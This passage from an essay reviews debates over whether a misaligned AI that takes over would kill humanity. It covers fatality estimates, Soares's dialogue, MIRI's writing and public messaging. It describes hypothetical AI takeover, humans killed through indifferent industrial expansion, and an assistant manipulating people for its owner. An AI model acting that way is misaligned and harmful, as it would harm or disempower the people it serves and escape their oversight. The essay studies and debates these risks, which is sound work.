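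He gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from their own preferences or from outside payment. He gives a 20% chance that such a motive isn't enough, perhaps because the AIs are impatient, are racing each other, or never get round to something so unimportant to them. That leaves 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%. He raises this to about 75%, because the AIs might care a lot or might not want to expand quickly. In the other 25% of cases, industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, and in 15% it kills everyone.

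Hostile motives add another 4% chance of extinction, because people feature so heavily in training that an AI might develop strange preferences about what to do with them. The takeover itself adds 5%, because killing people might help the AIs win or keep power. The total chance of extinction is about 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die on average, so expected deaths come to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half of humanity.

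The 85% estimate matters most. One reader of the Redwood Research notes thought the chance that AIs would care even a little was at most 10–15%. Combined with Greenblatt's 20%, that would put the chance of mass death from industrial expansion at about 90%. Greenblatt later became less optimistic, putting the chance that expansion kills more than half of people at perhaps 35%.

John Clark Levin, responding to Greenblatt in 2026, argued that a takeover would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. People would fight rather than watch the oceans boil, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids can hold deaths down for a while, but deaths soar once they fail. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

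He gives a 29% chance that humanity goes extinct or survives only as a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% die. These figures include scenarios without a takeover. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die. The estimates are consistent if takeover accounts for the 37% of cases in which more than 1% die, which would mean that about 78% of takeovers end in extinction or close to it.

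All of these estimates are personal judgements. Nobody has measured any of the probabilities that go into them.

| Estimate, given takeover | Chance that everyone dies | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | not given | 50% chance that billions die |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | 33% | 50% chance that over 99% die |
| Greenblatt, later edit to the 2023 figures | not given | 40% chance that over half die, 20% that over 99% die |
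| Greenblatt, September 2025 | 25% | about 50% of people die on average |
| Levin, 2026 | about 78%, counting a tiny remnant as extinction | about 89% of people die on average |

Greenblatt's 50% is an average, so it doesn't conflict with Levin's claim that few takeovers would kill about half of humanity. They disagree more about what would happen to the survivors if humans lost a war with the AI. Levin expects the AI to kill them because they would still be a threat. But guarding survivors with no army or industry would take very few resources, so an AI that cared about them even slightly could let them live.

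## Using the post to explain AI risk to newcomers

People who hear for the first time that an AI might kill everyone may stop worrying because they see no reason for it to hate us. *But why would the AI kill us?* helps these readers because Soares distinguishes indifference from malice in his first answer, and the rest of his argument doesn't depend on malice. An AI could kill people in the course of collecting sunlight without wanting them dead, just as a road builder can pave over a meadow without disliking it.

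The exchange about horses then leads the reader from the question of what an AI would do to the alignment problem. The sceptic's best hope is an AI that enjoys having people around, as some people enjoy having horses. Soares agrees that such an AI wouldn't kill anyone, but adds that nobody knows how to build one.

A beginner has to take Soares's word for how hard that second question is. As a commenter pointed out, most of the essays on the fragility of value predate GPT-3, the 2020 language model that preceded ChatGPT, so anyone who looked up Soares's search terms would learn little about the chatbots they had used.

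Newcomers also have to accept that an AI would have goals at all. When a commenter asked about this, another reader replied that developers make AIs in two main ways: they write programs that score possible actions against a goal, or they adjust a neural network until it succeeds at a task. If the task is hard enough, the second method probably produces a system that works out which actions would succeed and takes them. The commenter objected that people still supplied the goal in both cases. They did, but that is only reassuring if people can supply goals that are safe to pursue, which the other reader thought was hard.

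### Later versions for the public

Soares and Yudkowsky returned to these questions in their 2025 book. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 5*, that chapter covers an AI's motive for wiping humans out, humans' value as trading partners, and why an AI wouldn't leave humans alone in a big universe. The 2023 dialogue covers all of this too. The online material adds the claim that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, which applies to trade, labour and anything else people might offer.

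In the online answers to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky also discuss at length the idea that an AI might care about us slightly, which Soares had declined to argue in depth in 2023. They warn against treating alignment as a single scale. An AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, and might not give people even a small share of the future. They distinguish an AI that has all of our values but gives them little weight from one that has only some of them. The first might eventually do something for us, but the second could go badly wrong even if only one value were missing. For example, an AI that shared every human value except the love of novelty might repeat the same "best" day forever.

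They also doubt that an AI would come to care about free people getting what they want just because the idea appears in its training text. Picking up preferences so casually seems to them like a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure.

This is a better answer than two search terms, but much of it doesn't address a newcomer's question about why the AI would *kill* us. Several of the examples describe an AI that keeps people around and treats them strangely. People living the same pleasant day forever, for instance, have lost their future but are still alive.

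Another of the book's online answers, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, is for readers who wouldn't much mind if AIs replaced us. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether that would be so bad. Soares and Yudkowsky reply with a parable that Soares wrote in 2023. In it, an engineer is comforted that an AI's goals will at least be complex. The AI burns every human and the rest of the biosphere for fuel, then fills many galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are complex, since no two puppets make the same sounds, but nobody is left to watch them. As in the dialogue, the AI burns the biosphere, but the parable also gives readers a reason to care what happens to the rest of the universe.

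MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction published on its website in February 2025 and on LessWrong that August, argues for the premises Soares's answer needs before it takes up his question. It first argues that AI will not stop at human ability, which supports the premise about power that Soares assumed. In Go, for example, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. *The Problem* then argues that a superintelligence would pursue goals, and that they would be the wrong ones. It reaches Soares's question last, when it argues that wrong goals would be lethal.

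*The Problem* also rejects the idea that not knowing a superintelligence's plans is a reason for optimism. It claims that most of the states of the world a superintelligence could try to produce would be "incompatible with human life". That may well be true, but counting possible goals doesn't show how likely developers are to produce each one. A commenter on Greenblatt's fatality estimates made this objection to similar arguments, noting that developers are deliberately trying to copy human minds. Another participant replied that developers grow AIs by a process they don't fully understand, and can only steer how the AIs behave from the outside. So the number of possible goals matters more if training gives developers little control over which goals an AI ends up with.

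One LessWrong critic of MIRI's *The Problem* thought its conclusions relied on AI progress becoming very fast. The critic would have objected less if MIRI had concluded only that AI poses very large risks and that our survival is uncertain.

Shorter explanations keep some parts of Soares's post and change others. AISafety.info is a question-and-answer site from a team led by Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. *All AGI safety questions welcome*, a thread for basic questions, introduced the site to the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. One draft answer for AISafety.info keeps Soares's reply that an AI could harvest Earth and travel to the stars at the same time. A second draft keeps the contrast between malice and indifference, but changes the threat that people pose to the AI from building a rival, as in Soares's dialogue,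 to switching it off or changing its goals. The new threat is probably easier for a newcomer to picture.

Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* explains how an AI could have aims without having feelings, a step that Soares skipped. It compares an AI with a chess program that "aims" for checkmate, and imagines an assistant that manipulates people because its owner asked for a great TV at a great price. Karnofsky also uses "defeat" instead of "kill" in his title, which leaves him less to prove because an AI could defeat humanity without killing everyone.

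Soares now seems to start with the claim that developers grow AIs rather than craft them, and have very little ability to make them care about good things. He began there when the host of Clearer Thinking asked for the basic argument that AI would kill us. In the 2023 post, he left that claim to the end.

### September 2026

The question returned to the news in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and alignment researcher Evan Hubinger put the risk of human extinction above 10%. The news outlet Zeteo asked its readers whether they should be worried and published essays from both sides.

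Soares (2026) opens *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* with his usual conclusion, that building smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques would most likely kill everyone. He then says that a weaker view, which puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more if we rush, has become mainstream among AI researchers. He mentions the AI company employees who had quit or raised the alarm that week, and asks why the companies don't just stop.

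This opening relies on testimony from insiders, whereas the 2023 dialogue began with atoms and energy. Testimony is a sensible way to show general readers that the worry isn't fringe, but it doesn't explain why an AI would kill anyone.

Zeteo gave the opposing essay to Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic who is sceptical of warnings about the end of humanity. Other sceptics accept that an AI might have a motive to kill people but doubt that it could succeed. *Why misaligned AGI won't lead to mass killings*, a post on the EA Forum, grants that an AI might want to kill people "for whatever reason", but expects governments to respond with force as soon as it tried. It argues that the US military would never let any other force become stronger than itself.

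Soares's points about horses and Dyson spheres would not change this reader's mind. The first part of *The Problem* is more relevant, although it would still have to show that an AI could gain an advantage over armies before they noticed. An AI that gained power patiently, without attacking anyone, would give armies little to respond to.

### Is it honest to say that everyone will die?

The commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* who proposed superintelligent police also made the most serious complaint about how Soares and Yudkowsky talk to the public. The commenter argued that most people care far more about whether they, their families and their society will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, while Soares cares more about the galaxies. If AI probably wouldn't kill everyone, then predicting near-certain death would frighten people into supporting what Soares wants for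 other reasons. Because the prediction is convenient for him, the commenter said, he should check it as carefully as he would an inconvenient one. The commenter added that climate activists, similarly, shouldn't say that missing the next emissions target will soon kill 100% of humans.

Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He agreed that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would be stuck in the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely and said he meant literal death. He defended leaving out exotic afterlives by pointing out that most people say they believe in an afterlife and still warn their friends about lethal dangers without adding a caveat.

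The comparison works for people who die and come back, but Christiano and the commenter had in mind people whom the AI never kills. Soares also admitted that he had given these questions limited attention because he was mostly focused on making the future of the universe wonderful, which is roughly what the commenter was worried about.

At least one reader had assumed that people on the forum thought extinction more than 90% likely if AI was misaligned, and was surprised to learn from the comments that extinction was not the consensus.

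Greenblatt took up the complaint in later discussions. He found Soares and Yudkowsky somewhat disingenuous, at least in the past, because they talked about literally everyone dying but admitted when questioned that an AI might plausibly spare some people. He compared this to someone who says they work on stopping Vladimir Putin from killing everybody in the United States. If asked whether they expect Putin to do that, that person would have to say no and explain that they really want to stop him from gaining power.

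Greenblatt accepted some simplification. He thought Soares and Yudkowsky could fairly say that a takeover *will* kill everyone if they put the chance that it kills literally everyone above 75%. But he doubted that they put it that high, or that they had answered the best counterarguments. A colleague of theirs at MIRI replied that even a 10% chance of humanity getting a small future on an asteroid or in an alien zoo would be enough to make the colleague speak less confidently, but thought the chance was much lower.

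The two sides roughly agree about when it is honest to say "everyone will die", but disagree about how likely that outcome is. The sentence is misleading if Greenblatt's 2025 estimate of a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover is right, and a fair summary if the MIRI colleague is right. The colleague also recognised the temptation to mislead, and would want MIRI to change its message, even to a less punchy one, if it came to expect that people would survive while the rest of the universe went to waste.

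Soares has since said he was somewhat persuaded that it could mislead people not to mention even the possibility that an AI or aliens might store their brains and run them later. When Greenblatt published his estimates in 2025, Soares replied that these cases were too exotic, and too similar to death, to need a caveat in a basic explanation, but that he was happy to acknowledge them. He has also said that his 30-minute talks aim only to convince people that the risk is more than 5%. Greenblatt's estimates are compatible with that claim, though they count against the book's title.

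Soares and Yudkowsky now also tell the public that they care about the people alive today and the long-term future. They see no conflict between the two because they think holding off on superintelligence is best for both. This answers the suspicion that they have a hidden priority, but it doesn't show that they are right to predict that AI would kill us.

A caveat about survival can also mislead people. One participant in these debates worried that people who heard only about death and small utopias would overlook the possibility of futures worse than death. An honest short explanation might therefore need to say that survival is possible without implying that survivors would be happy.

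### Do newcomers need the part about death?

Greenblatt also objected that the question shouldn't matter so much. When a commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* praised Soares for simplifying a point where potential converts get stuck, Greenblatt replied that he really hoped it wasn't a sticking point. He thought misaligned AIs taking over the world would be terrible and frightening whether or not they then killed everyone.

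The first commenter explained that the potential converts were people who had just heard Elon Musk mention AI risk and wanted to know what it meant. These people may not be picturing a takeover. If they imagine the AI flying off into space while life on Earth carries on, they have no reason to be frightened, and Soares's answer about sunlight shows them what they have missed.

Another commenter thought that many people get stuck on the idea of an AI rearranging their atoms into a better trading partner, because they don't believe any technology could do this. The commenter suggested pointing out to them that an AI could exploit human biases to talk people into things. This is easier to believe than nanotechnology, but it supports a story about losing control better than one about everybody dying.

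A small EA Forum poll from December 2025 is relevant to whether losing control is alarming enough. Participants picked from a ranked list the mildest outcome they would call "doom". About 80% of the 21 who answered did not count disempowerment as doom. In separate questions, the median estimate was 15% for a catastrophe with mass loss of life and 15% for disempowerment without such a catastrophe. Only 12 people answered the catastrophe question.

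The wording probably explains much of the 80%. In the list's bloodless takeovers, the AI blocked rival AIs and kept people from settling space, but human welfare rose rapidly. People understandably hesitated to call this doom, and they might have answered differently about a takeover that left them poor or afraid. One reader rejected the middle of the list, arguing that people who are powerless, worthless and in the way "just end up dead". If that is right, someone who starts by explaining loss of control will soon have to explain why people would die anyway.

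The participants were also regular readers of a forum that often discusses AI risk, so their answers don't show how a newcomer would react. The poll does suggest that "humanity loses control" is too vague to alarm some people, and that someone who explains the risk without mentioning death should say what people would lose.

No experiment seems to have tested Soares's argument on newcomers. A useful one would randomly assign people who know little about AI to read his dialogue, a version about losing control of AI, or something unrelated. Besides measuring how worried they became, it would ask how likely they thought it was that an AI would kill everyone, and what that depended on. Their answers would show whether they had noticed that the argument is about an indifferent AI.
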